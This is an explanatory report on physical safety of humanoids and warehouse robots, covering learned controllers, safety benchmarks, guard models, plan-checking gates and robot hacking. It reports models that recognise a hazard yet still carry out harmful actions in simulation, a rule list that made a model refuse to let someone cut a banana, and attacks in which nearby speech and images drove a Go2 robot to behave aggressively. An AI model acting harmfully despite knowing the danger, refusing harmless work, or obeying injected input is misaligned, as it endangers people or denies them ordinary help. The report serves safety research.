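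Cutting the power is a good response when a humanoid is hanging from a frame, because it cannot fall. Choosing the speed limit that triggers the cut is harder. To recover from a shove, a robot might have to move its foot 40 cm in a quarter of a second, an average of 1.6 m/s. But under the contact formula for robot arms, a foot with an effective mass of 3 kg should be moving no faster than about 0.6 m/s if it hits a standing person's shin. A limit high enough for the robot to recover its balance would therefore also allow a painful kick.

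Checks in the main software can catch some mistakes that a speed limit misses. Atkeson's team estimated the forces between its humanoid and its surroundings and froze the robot when those forces looked wrong. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, also describes this approach. During a rehearsal, as the robot stepped sideways, the cage around its head caught on a door frame. The program detected the unexpected force and kept both feet on the ground. The team credits these checks with preventing several falls, but the checks run in the robot's controller and would stop working if the controller crashed.

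An independent safety controller probably wouldn't have caught MIT's throttle error either. Pressing a foot down is an ordinary movement, and it was dangerous only because the robot was climbing out of a car. To recognise the danger, the controller would have to interpret what the robot was doing and where it was, which requires much more complicated software. Designers keep safety controllers simple partly because complicated software is more likely to contain errors.

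## Why do learned controllers make dangerous movements?

A learned controller can injure someone without any bug in its program. It learns movements that score well or match examples in training, and most training includes no people who could be hurt. It also becomes unreliable in conditions missing from its training, and small errors can lead the robot into them. When researchers tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulated kitchens in 2026, the robots broke a safety limit in roughly half of the tasks they completed.

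### Learning to walk by reward

Engineers who train a walking policy do not program the steps. They write a formula that scores each moment of simulated movement, for example with points for keeping to the requested speed and deductions for falling. The policy starts with more or less random movements, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that the expected total

*R* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

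goes up. Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the scores at successive moments, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later scores count for less. This method is called reinforcement learning. A student project described in Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* used it for the legs of a Unitree G1 that moves totes, and planned the arm movements separately.

A humanoid can learn to get up from the floor in the same way. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a G1 to get up from under obstacles by running 4,096 simulations at once. Fifty times a second, their policy receives 93 numbers: the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of each of 29 joints, and the previous command. It returns a target angle for each joint, and a simple formula converts each target into a motor torque:

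*τ* = *K*ₚ(*q*_target − *q*) − *K*_d *q̇*

The motor pushes harder the further the joint angle *q* is from its target, and the second term damps the movement. A sudden jump in the target therefore makes the motor push suddenly and hard.

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the simulator's settings in the hope that the range will include the real robot's values. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) varied the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1, changed the trunk's mass by −2 to +5 kg, and delayed commands by up to 100 milliseconds.

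### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA usually learns from recordings of a robot doing the task, often under remote control. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movement that came next. Training reduces the average difference between the model's predicted movements and the recorded ones. This method is called behaviour cloning.

This measure of error takes no account of consequences, so an arm that strays 1 cm towards an empty part of the table gets the same penalty as one that strays 1 cm towards somebody's fingers. Safe examples help only indirectly. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation. The models could learn what a safe path looks like, but not which movements to avoid or how to back away after a mistake.

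### Conditions missing from training

A neural network returns a command for any input, even one unlike anything it was trained on. Gao and colleagues point out that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. The Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane was probably an example, since its policy was meant for a robot with its feet on the ground.

The simulator can also leave out something important. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a policy on a simulated G1 with simplified body shapes. The policy succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts, even with the detailed shapes restored, but failed all five attempts on a real, flat floor. They think the real robot touched the floor in ways the policy had not learned to handle.

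| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on a real G1 |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, full training | 95% | 78%, on six kinds of ground |
| He and colleagues, simplified body shapes | 94% | 0 of 5, on a flat floor |
| Lu and colleagues, under an obstacle | 89% to 99% | 63% (95 of 150), in seven scenes |

The real tests used different scenes from the simulated ones, so the drop is not all due to the simulator. But it shows that a 95% success rate in simulation is a poor predictor of how the robot will do on a particular floor. On slopes and snow, He and colleagues' robot sometimes got partway to its feet and fell again, which could injure someone who had come to help.

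### The kick in February 2026

In a video that spread in February 2026, a G1 loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be its operator tries to grab it as it falls. The robot hits the ground, thrashes its limbs and kicks the man in the nose, according to Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*.

The usual explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video and claims to work for Booster Robotics, a rival humanoid maker. Chen wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and kicked the man while trying to get up. Landymore finds this plausible because other videos show G1s thrashing after they fall, though not after every fall. Landymore's article includes no confirmation from Unitree.

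Research on teaching robots to get up supports part of Chen's explanation. Huang and colleagues found that training with rewards alone tended to produce "violent and jerky motions", with robots hitting the ground hard and bouncing. In the first stage of training, He and colleagues penalized rough movement only weakly, and the simulated robot got up in less than a second. They considered this too dangerous for a real robot and slowed the movement to eight seconds before training the final policy.

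Published policies are rewarded for more than standing up. *AGILE* (2026) gives a large bonus for standing but also rewards good posture, and other reward functions penalise jerky commands and high torque. These penalties mainly protect the robot, and none of the reward functions has a term for hitting a person. The "safety" terms in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) protect the robot's hardware, and He and colleagues' safety scores measure how close the motors and joints come to their limits.

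It is also unclear whether the robot in the video was using a learned get-up policy. In early 2025, He and colleagues found that the G1's built-in get-up program was a hand-designed sequence. It took about 11 seconds, moved both sides of the body symmetrically and worked only when the robot was lying on its back, which does not seem to match the thrashing in the video. Unitree may have replaced that program by 2026, or the performers may have installed their own software. The performance program may also have kept running after the robot fell. The robot's logs could show which program was active, but nobody has published them.

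Chen's account is therefore a reasonable guess, but there is better support for the weaker claim that a get-up policy like those published could kick someone because neither its reward nor its sensors are designed to account for people. Lu and colleagues' policy has no camera and learned to push aside whatever blocks the robot's way up, so it cannot distinguish a board from a person bending over the robot. Its training penalises pushing on the obstacle only above 300 N, which is more than the 280 N limit for brief contact with an adult's chest.

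### Small errors that grow

A policy that copies recorded movements is most reliable close to the recordings. If each command moves a robot's hand 1 mm off course and the policy corrects a tenth of the total error at each step, the error settles at about 1 cm. In positions that the recordings do not cover, the policy's corrections may increase the error instead. If the error grows by 5% per step, plus the same 1 mm, a hand that starts on course would be about 21 cm off after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten commands a second.

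If a policy never recovers after going off course, the time it spends off course grows faster than the length of the task. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step, it spends on average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task.

Humanoids trained to copy human dances or martial arts have the same weakness. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid on videos of martial artists. They explain that such videos contain no examples of lost balance, so a policy that only copies them does not learn what to do after a shove. They therefore started some simulated runs from random falls, and the same policy learned to perform martial arts moves, resist shoves and get up again. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a similar policy that lets the 64.5 kg humanoid Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and get up.

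This makes a robot less likely to get lost after a disturbance, but may make it more dangerous to approach after a fall. The G1 recovers in about 0.7 seconds without anyone switching modes, so someone leaning over it would have very little time to move away. If its head rises by a metre in that time, it averages 1.4 m/s. Under the contact formula for robot arms, a part with an effective mass of 3 kg should touch a face at no more than about 0.18 m/s.

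### How often is a completed task also safe?

Most tests of VLAs measure only whether the robot finishes the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (an arm working at a table) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). It tests 24 models and checks each task for up to eight kinds of violation, such as a contact force above 200 N, an unrelated object moved by more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted by more than 15 degrees.

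Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, and about 75% to 83% of those completed tasks were also safe. In the kitchens, only 44% to 62% of completed tasks were safe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 82% of its kitchen tasks, the most of any model, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Some of these violations come from the task or the choice of limits. Every model broke at least one limit every time it moved an object from a drawer to a counter, so the task may be impossible within the limits. When Fan and colleagues moderately tightened or loosened the limits, the ranking of the models changed little, but the percentages depend on where the limits are set.

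*LIBERO-Safety* is more relevant to injury because some of its tasks include simulated human hands holding objects. The robot arm must complete the task without touching the hands, and a collision ends the attempt. Each figure below is the success rate over 150 attempts.

| Model | Still hands | Moving hands | Unfamiliar objects and hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 51% | 43% |
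| π₀ | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| π₀.₅ | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| UniVLA | 18% | 30% | 19% |
| VLA-JEPA | 45% | 53% | 47% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 51% | 52% | 49% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 55% | 50% |

Seven of the eight models did better with moving hands than with still ones, perhaps because a moving hand sometimes moved out of the way. With unfamiliar objects and hand positions, the arm controlled by π₀.₅ collided with something in 10% of attempts. It failed without a collision in about another 39%, often because it hesitated, took a roundabout path or picked up the wrong object. Training on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500 raised the collision rate to 12.7%.

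### Which changes make a robot less safe?

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. To find out what makes robots less safe, they tested five models on ten of these scenarios, changing the scene, the camera image or the wording of the instruction one at a time.

Changing the scene reduced safety the most. Added hazards and tighter gaps steadily reduced the number of tasks completed safely and increased a running score for time spent in or near danger. Poor lighting, new viewpoints and blocked views also made the robots less safe, sometimes before their success rate had fallen much. Ordinary rewording of instructions had little effect, but ambiguous or malicious instructions made the robots considerably less safe. A model can also misjudge what a clear instruction implies.

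Cui and colleagues' results for π₀.₅ also show that changing the scene can lead to more collisions. In a different set of tasks, where the arm had to avoid objects on a table, rearranging those objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. The success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, so a test that counted only successes would have missed most of the change.

The studies disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Of the four models that Lyu and colleagues compared in full, the best broke a hard safety limit in 21% of its attempts and the worst in 49%. But across the five models that Fan and colleagues tested under identical conditions in the kitchens, the share of safe attempts stayed between 49% and 52%, even though the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%. This may be partly because some tasks almost force a violation. Greater skill probably prevents clumsy accidents,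 but it does not prevent contact that neither the training nor the test penalises.

### What can a simulated tabletop test say about injury?

These tests can compare models and expose serious weaknesses before anyone stands near the robot. If an arm often hits simulated hands, there is no good reason to trust its model near real ones. A good score is much weaker evidence of safety, for several reasons:

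- **People.** Fan and colleagues' scenes contain none. Cui and colleagues' simulated hands do not flinch, reach for a falling object or lean on the table.
- **Force.** Simulators handle brief impacts poorly. Fan and colleagues warn that theirs smooths out short peaks in force. Their threshold of 200 N is also above the clamping limits for the chest (140 N) and face (65 N).
- **The rest of the robot.** The tests score the model alone. A safety controller might stop a real arm before a collision, but a real robot also has delays and worn parts.
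- **Exposure.** A collision in 10% of attempts is not an injury rate, which would also depend on how often hands are in the way and how hard the robot hits them.

Tabletop arms also cannot fall over or drive into someone, so we can infer little from the results about walking humanoids or autonomous mobile robots (AMRs). But in a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 completed tasks were unsafe, so the problem also occurs outside the simulator.

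### Penalties in training

The most direct remedy is to penalise dangerous movements during training. Fan and colleagues ran π₀.₅ 1,600 times on one set of tabletop tasks and selected 607 pairs of successful runs, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting position. They then trained the model to prefer the safe run. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The improvement was large for so little training data, but about one attempt in eleven still broke a safety limit.

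A penalty discourages a movement without forbidding it. Suppose a faster way of getting up earns 2 extra points, and hitting someone loses 100. If the faster movement hits someone in 1 simulated run out of 100, the average loss is 1 point per run, so training still favours the faster movement. Raising the penalty helps, but overly strict penalties can prevent learning. When He and colleagues applied all their restrictions from the start, the robot never learned to get up.

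During training, Huang and colleagues gradually tightened a cap on how far each command could move a joint. This makes the robot move more gently even when it hasn't detected a person, but the robot still needs enough speed and strength to stand up. Directly penalising contact with people would require simulated people in training and sensors that let the policy detect them.

### Detectors for unfamiliar situations

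A detector compares the robot's current sensor readings with its training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. A simple version summarises the readings as a list of numbers *x* and calculates

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

where *m* is the average in the training data and *S* describes how much the numbers normally vary together. A difference of 10 cm then counts for little if that number often varied by 10 cm in training, and for a lot if it hardly varied at all. Another version trains several networks on the same task and raises an alarm when their commands disagree.

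The threshold is hard to choose. A detector that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 would interrupt the robot 36 times an hour, but a looser threshold would miss more real problems. Because the detector responds to unfamiliarity rather than danger, it may also react to a new poster on the wall and miss a hand in a familiar place. If the detector is itself a trained network, it can fail in new conditions too, as the G1 stopping monitor did on floors with more grip.

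An alarm may also come too late. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, excessive force typically lasted for a single control step, with little build-up beforehand. A detector that measured only force would usually go off after the blow had landed. Even an early alarm must trigger a safe response, and switching off the motors is not safe for a humanoid in mid-stride.

### Filters that change a command

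A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest command that keeps within a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. As *h* gets smaller, the condition allows it to shrink only more slowly, so it never falls below zero if the calculation is right.

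Suppose an AMR must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.5 m, and if the person stands still, *h* shrinks at the AMR's speed. With *α* = 1.5 per second, the AMR may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 1.5 m away, 0.75 m/s from 1 m and 0.15 m/s from 0.6 m. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it.

To calculate d*h*/d*t*, the filter needs a model of how the robot moves:

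d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *f* describes how that state changes without a command, and *g* describes the effect of the command *u*. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the AMR in the earlier braking example needs 0.86 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so it can stop in time for a person 1.5 m away. With a heavy load it needs 1.43 m and would stop only 7 cm from the person.

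The model must also account for the person's movement. If someone walks towards the AMR at 1.6 m/s, the same condition requires the vehicle to be backing away at 0.1 m/s by the time they are 1.5 m apart. A filter that assumes people stand still would let it drive on at full speed. A filter also cannot keep the robot away from a hand that the camera has missed. Lyu and colleagues point out that barrier functions assume the hazard has already been specified, so they do not correct earlier mistakes in perception or in understanding an instruction.

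Cui and colleagues' results show how much accurate information helps. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the simulated scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of attempts, whereas π₀.₅, which had to rely on camera images, collided in 10%. Safety filters, like the planner, use a geometric description of the scene to calculate whether a movement is safe.

Filters are harder to use on a humanoid because the robot may need to step quickly to avoid falling, and that step could hit a person's shin. A speed limit for its feet creates the same conflict. Sometimes no command can both protect the person and prevent the fall, so the engineer has to decide in advance which takes priority. In the February accident, a filter would have had to locate the man's face and predict how the robot would move while he was pulling on it.

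## How does a robot come to choose a harmful action?

A robot can injure someone by correctly carrying out an instruction that it should have refused. The movement itself may be slow, smooth and free of collisions, but the decision to make it is wrong. Most current AI models recognise the danger when asked about it, but many go ahead anyway when they control the robot. Written rules, screening models and checks on plans each catch some bad decisions, but none of them work if the hazard goes undetected.

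### Bad movements and bad decisions

A robot that knocks over a glass while reaching for a plate has made a good decision but carried it out badly. Fan and colleagues traced, step by step, a successful run in which a robot pushed aside an object unrelated to its task and left it out of place. More careful movement would prevent such errors. It would not prevent a robot from handing someone a knife blade first, because the robot can do so with a firm grip and at a speed low enough to pass any filter that limits movement.

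An AMR can make a similar mistake. If it leaves a pallet where it was told to, but just around a blind corner, the next person to walk past may trip over it. The AMR's scanner would not prevent this, because nobody is nearby when the robot puts the pallet down.

A robot can cause harm by following an ordinary instruction if its surroundings make the action dangerous. For example, "Close the microwave" is dangerous if a cat is sitting in the path of the door. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in simulation with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model identified closing the door as risky when asked. When it controlled a robot arm, it produced a plan to keep clear of the cat, but then closed the door and hit the cat.

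Whether a robot can refuse an instruction depends on its software. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only movements, and its training recordings show robots doing tasks, not declining them. A planner built on a vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text, so it can produce a refusal, a question or a different step.

### What models know about danger

The best-known tests of a robot's judgement are the ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which draws on hospital injury reports and photographs of ordinary rooms. AI models added hazards to the photographs, such as a small child beside the robot, and wrote safe and unsafe instructions for each scene. People voted on which instructions were undesirable. The judgements of Google's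 Gemini 1.5 Pro matched theirs in 83.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder second version, with 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then work out how a proposed action would change the danger.

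The three leading models of September 2025 correctly identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at predicting the effect of an action, where the top score was 74%. Recognising risks was also harder in video than in text, with accuracy 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. A robot needs both of these weaker skills because it works from camera images and has to choose actions.

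Timing is another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. An AMR moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.1 m in that time, more than its stopping distance in the earlier braking example.

### Seeing a collision coming

Good judgement also depends on seeing where the robot's own body is. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this ability in vision-language models with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. The models received images from three moments in each clip. In one task they had to classify the robot as touching a person, touching its surroundings or moving safely. In the other they had to warn of a collision before it happened. Each task had 450 clips, divided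 equally among the three possible answers.

The main score combines precision *P*, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Wang and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the three answers and averaged the results. The best of the three models reached 56% on either task, while a human expert reached 74% on the same kind of evidence. The human score comes from only one person, who often missed light contact that no camera showed clearly.

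Averaged across the models and types of input, contact with the surroundings was the hardest to recognise, identified in 21% of clips compared with 39% for contact with a person. The models did better at predicting a collision with a person (57% correct), but those clips ended only 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The AMR in the braking example needs 0.95 seconds to stop from full speed, so even a correct warning would have come too late to prevent the impact.

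False alarms were common too. When the robot passed close to a person without touching them, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of clips and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 34%. Replacing the camera images with an overhead map of the room and everyone's movements cut these figures to 34% and 6%, but made the models worse at recognising contact already happening. A laser scanner that measures distance directly is a much better basis for an emergency stop.

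### Knowing the danger and acting anyway

There are good reasons to expect robots' judgement to improve. Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer safety limits when they had more time to reason. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer robot planner beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The planner also stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

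A model can answer a safety question correctly and still choose a harmful action. Chang and colleagues tested for this with 91 hazardous household scenes, including lit burners, electrical outlets and medicine near a child. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the only safe choice was to refuse. Twelve vision-language models controlled a simulated arm by choosing steps such as "pick" and "place", and could refuse at any point. In a separate test, each model saw the same scenes and instructions and answered whether following the instructions would be risky.

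| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused while in control | Failed for another reason | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 94% | 3% |

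GPT-6 Luna recognised nearly every danger when asked, but still caused harm in most attempts. The first column covers only hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would score 100%, but that cannot explain why the model caused harm so often. A likelier explanation is that asking about danger directs the model's attention to it, and nobody asks while the robot is working. In 49% of the harmful attempts, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

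Greater skill can also make a robot more dangerous. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm mainly because it could not do the tasks. The same was true of the VLAs, which almost never stayed still in response to a hazard. When Chang and colleagues trained the VLA π₀.₅ on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

The strongest models made a different kind of mistake. In about two-thirds of its harmful attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 identified a danger and continued the task while trying to avoid it. In one, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision but not against poisoning. Poisoning was the hardest category across all twelve models, with harm in 61% of attempts. Placing a closed bottle on a table doesn't look violent, and the injury would happen later.

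The simulator checks only whether the robot has created a dangerous situation, such as medicine within a child's reach, not whether anyone is hurt. The basic instructions to the models also did not mention safety, though a careful manufacturer's instructions presumably would. Even so, the gap between how the models answer questions and how they act is large enough that a high score on a question-and-answer test should count for little in a safety assessment.

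Google DeepMind has started testing decisions more directly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. Google reports progress, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

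### Written rules

The simplest check is to add safety rules to the text the model receives with every instruction. Sermanet and colleagues call such a list a constitution. They had AI models write rules based on dangerous scenes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. People can read and edit the rules, and a hospital can use different ones from a factory.

Good rules help somewhat. On questions based on injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's answers 89.7% of the time without rules and 94.7% of the time with six rules. The match fell to 87.6% with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human. In a live demonstration, a model refused to allow someone to cut a banana because its rules protected fragile objects.

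A rule also has no effect if the model does not apply it to the images it receives. Jindal and colleagues gave models written limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit. Training one model on 200 examples brought its violation rate below that of every other model tested, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

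Chang and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit from reminding the models that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings. The reminder reduced harm from 37% to 30% of attempts, but the models still refused only 37% of the time.

Sermanet and colleagues warn that including their longest rules in every request would slow the robot's decisions. One list had about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. It brought agreement across the whole benchmark to 87.7%, but two short rules with 929 characters reached 88.8%. The long list was much better only when the researchers simulated a compromised model, so an ordinary robot may gain little from using it.

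### Screening the instruction

Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have used prompts to make language-driven robots act harmfully, so it is worth having a second model screen each instruction before the robot's main model receives it. Chatbot companies already use such guard models to block harmful requests.

Guard models built for chatbots mostly catch harm that the user states openly. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached 51 harmful reasons to five ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They wrote each reason in three ways, from implied to blunt, and added a harmless version for comparison, keeping the task itself the same throughout.

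| How the instruction expressed the harm | Flagged by three guard models | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reason | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 0% to 6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 0% to 33% | 96% |
| Harm announced bluntly | 92% to 98% | 100% |

The robot model π₀.₅ completed 95% to 97% of the tasks regardless of the reason for them. With two of the three guards, it therefore completed the task without triggering an alarm in 95% of the attempts with implied harm. Ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the guards' failure, because people understood most of these instructions.

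Making the guards more sensitive caused more false alarms. Most of them caught more than half of the implied cases only when Karne and Balaji accepted alarms on about 10% of harmless instructions. At that rate, a robot that receives 200 harmless instructions a day would pause about 20 times. The study covers only one simulated kitchen, but in any building, a guard that reads only text cannot detect what is around the robot, such as a cat beside the microwave.

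A guard that can see the camera images can catch more harmful commands. Sermanet and colleagues gave a second model images of seven dangerous driving situations, each with a harmful command. It caught five without special instructions and all seven with suitable rules or prompts, but seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Images would not help in the cream cheese example, because the danger there lies in the reason for the task, which the scene may not show.

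Screening an instruction once delays only the start of the task. Continuous screening is harder because each check has to finish before the robot does harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two models. A small, fast model grades each camera image green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once, and yellow triggers a larger model to reason about the scene while the small one continues grading images.

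Their design checks one image per second while everything looks safe and five per second after a warning, so a hazard could be visible for almost a second before the next check. They set the deadline for stepping in at 200 milliseconds before harm becomes unavoidable, but the G1 in the Siemens study took 300 to 1,000 milliseconds to stop. An alarm that met the deadline could still be too late for a humanoid like that.

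### Checking the plan before it runs

A pre-execution gate tests commands or plans against explicit hazard conditions and blocks any that fail. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such gate, called SafeGate. A language model first lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, including hazards the robot might leave behind, such as something to trip over. The software then matches each hazard to a library of human-written conditions.

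A fixed program decides whether to authorise the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks for any important information that is missing. If the library has no entry for a hazard, the program blocks the command until somebody writes one. Otherwise it authorises the task and compiles the conditions that the plan must satisfy.

Suppose someone tells a robot to take hot coffee to their daughter. The program should first ask how old she is. If she is an adult, it might require that the cup have a lid before the robot lifts it, that the cup stay upright throughout, and that the robot stop immediately if the coffee spills. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, tests the whole plan before the robot moves.

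Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 written tasks. It accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that check commands against constraints accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, the language model inside SafeGate, to judge each command by itself, it also accepted none of the unsafe commands, but it accepted far fewer of the safe ones (51.8%).

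SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask a question. It asked in only 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. It had no failures in 100 unsafe commands, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

The gate also depends on the language model that lists the hazards, because if the model omits one, the fixed program does not check for it. In the tests, SafeGate received a written description of each scene, but a working robot would have to produce that description from its sensors. If the description left out a cat, for example, the hazard list would leave it out too.

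The analysis, any questions to the user and repairs to a faulty plan all delay the robot's start, though Obi and colleagues do not report how long these steps take. Once the robot is moving, SafeGate checks its conditions before and after each action. A faster system would be needed to protect someone who steps into the robot's path during an action.

Explicit conditions should be easier to write for a warehouse than for a home, because an AMR does only a few kinds of task on a known floor. Managers could mark fire exits, stairs and blind corners on its map, and an ordinary program could reject any plan that leaves a load there. The program would need no language model and add almost no delay. But it would still allow the AMR to park against a ladder put up that morning, unless a sensor or a worker added the ladder to the map.

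## Can an intruder turn a robot into a hazard?

Someone who breaks into a robot's main computer may be able to drive the robot towards people, switch off its obstacle avoidance or make it fall. Security researchers have taken over robots, including a humanoid that then rushed at a journalist and swung its fist. But there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder using a robot to injure someone. A safety controller that nobody can reach over the network still limits what a hijacked robot can do, though it cannot stop a humanoid from falling.

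### The ways in

Staff often set up a robot from a phone, and a fleet server sends it jobs. The manufacturer's cloud service collects data from the robot and delivers updates. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, by CIIRC, a Czech university institute, describes both as standard in humanoids. An intruder can try to get in through any of these connections.

An intruder may be able to reach a robot by local radio, which includes Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the link to a handheld remote control. The intruder has to be nearby, but could be on the other side of a wall. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes an official Spanish warning about the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. According to the warning, which lists no fix, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, change its sensors and operate its emergency stop without a login.

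Attackers can exploit a flaw in a cloud service from anywhere in the world. When the security firm IOActive (2026) tested a robot lawnmower, access to that one machine led to the manufacturer's server and control of 267 connected robots. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) showed that an attacker could also take control of Unitree's Go2 robot dog by tampering with ready-made actions stored in its phone app.

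In a warehouse, the fleet server is probably the most valuable target because it commands every AMR. Weak passwords have exposed AMRs before. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) records that anyone on the same network as an AMR made by MiR could copy its indoor maps using publicly known default credentials. The flaw did not by itself give control of the vehicle.

An update can replace all of a robot's software. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's updates, so a robot might accept an altered one. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026, but there was no publicly known way to install such an update without the owner noticing. Another security report lists altered updates among the fears behind the US restriction on foreign-made robots.

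A robot with a language model can also follow instructions in nearby speech or images. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes tests in which speech and images near a Go2 made it behave aggressively. The researchers used Google's Gemini Robotics models and did not break into the robot. Better passwords would not have helped, because the speech and images reached the robot through its camera and microphone, which were working normally.

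A database launched in December 2026 lists 255 weaknesses specific to robots. Modern Robotics reports that intruders could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user, and that only 127 had a confirmed fix. The compilers judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These counts cover only published flaws, so they do not show how vulnerable a typical robot is.

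### What an intruder could cause

The most obvious danger is unwanted movement. An intruder could order an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) to drive down an aisle at full speed, but the robot's scanner should still stop it before it reaches a person.

An intruder could injure the operators of a factory robot arm by falsifying its status display, according to the security company TrendAI. A technician might reach into the arm's path because the display falsely shows that it has stopped. Cutting the power and padlocking the switch off would protect the technician whatever the display shows.

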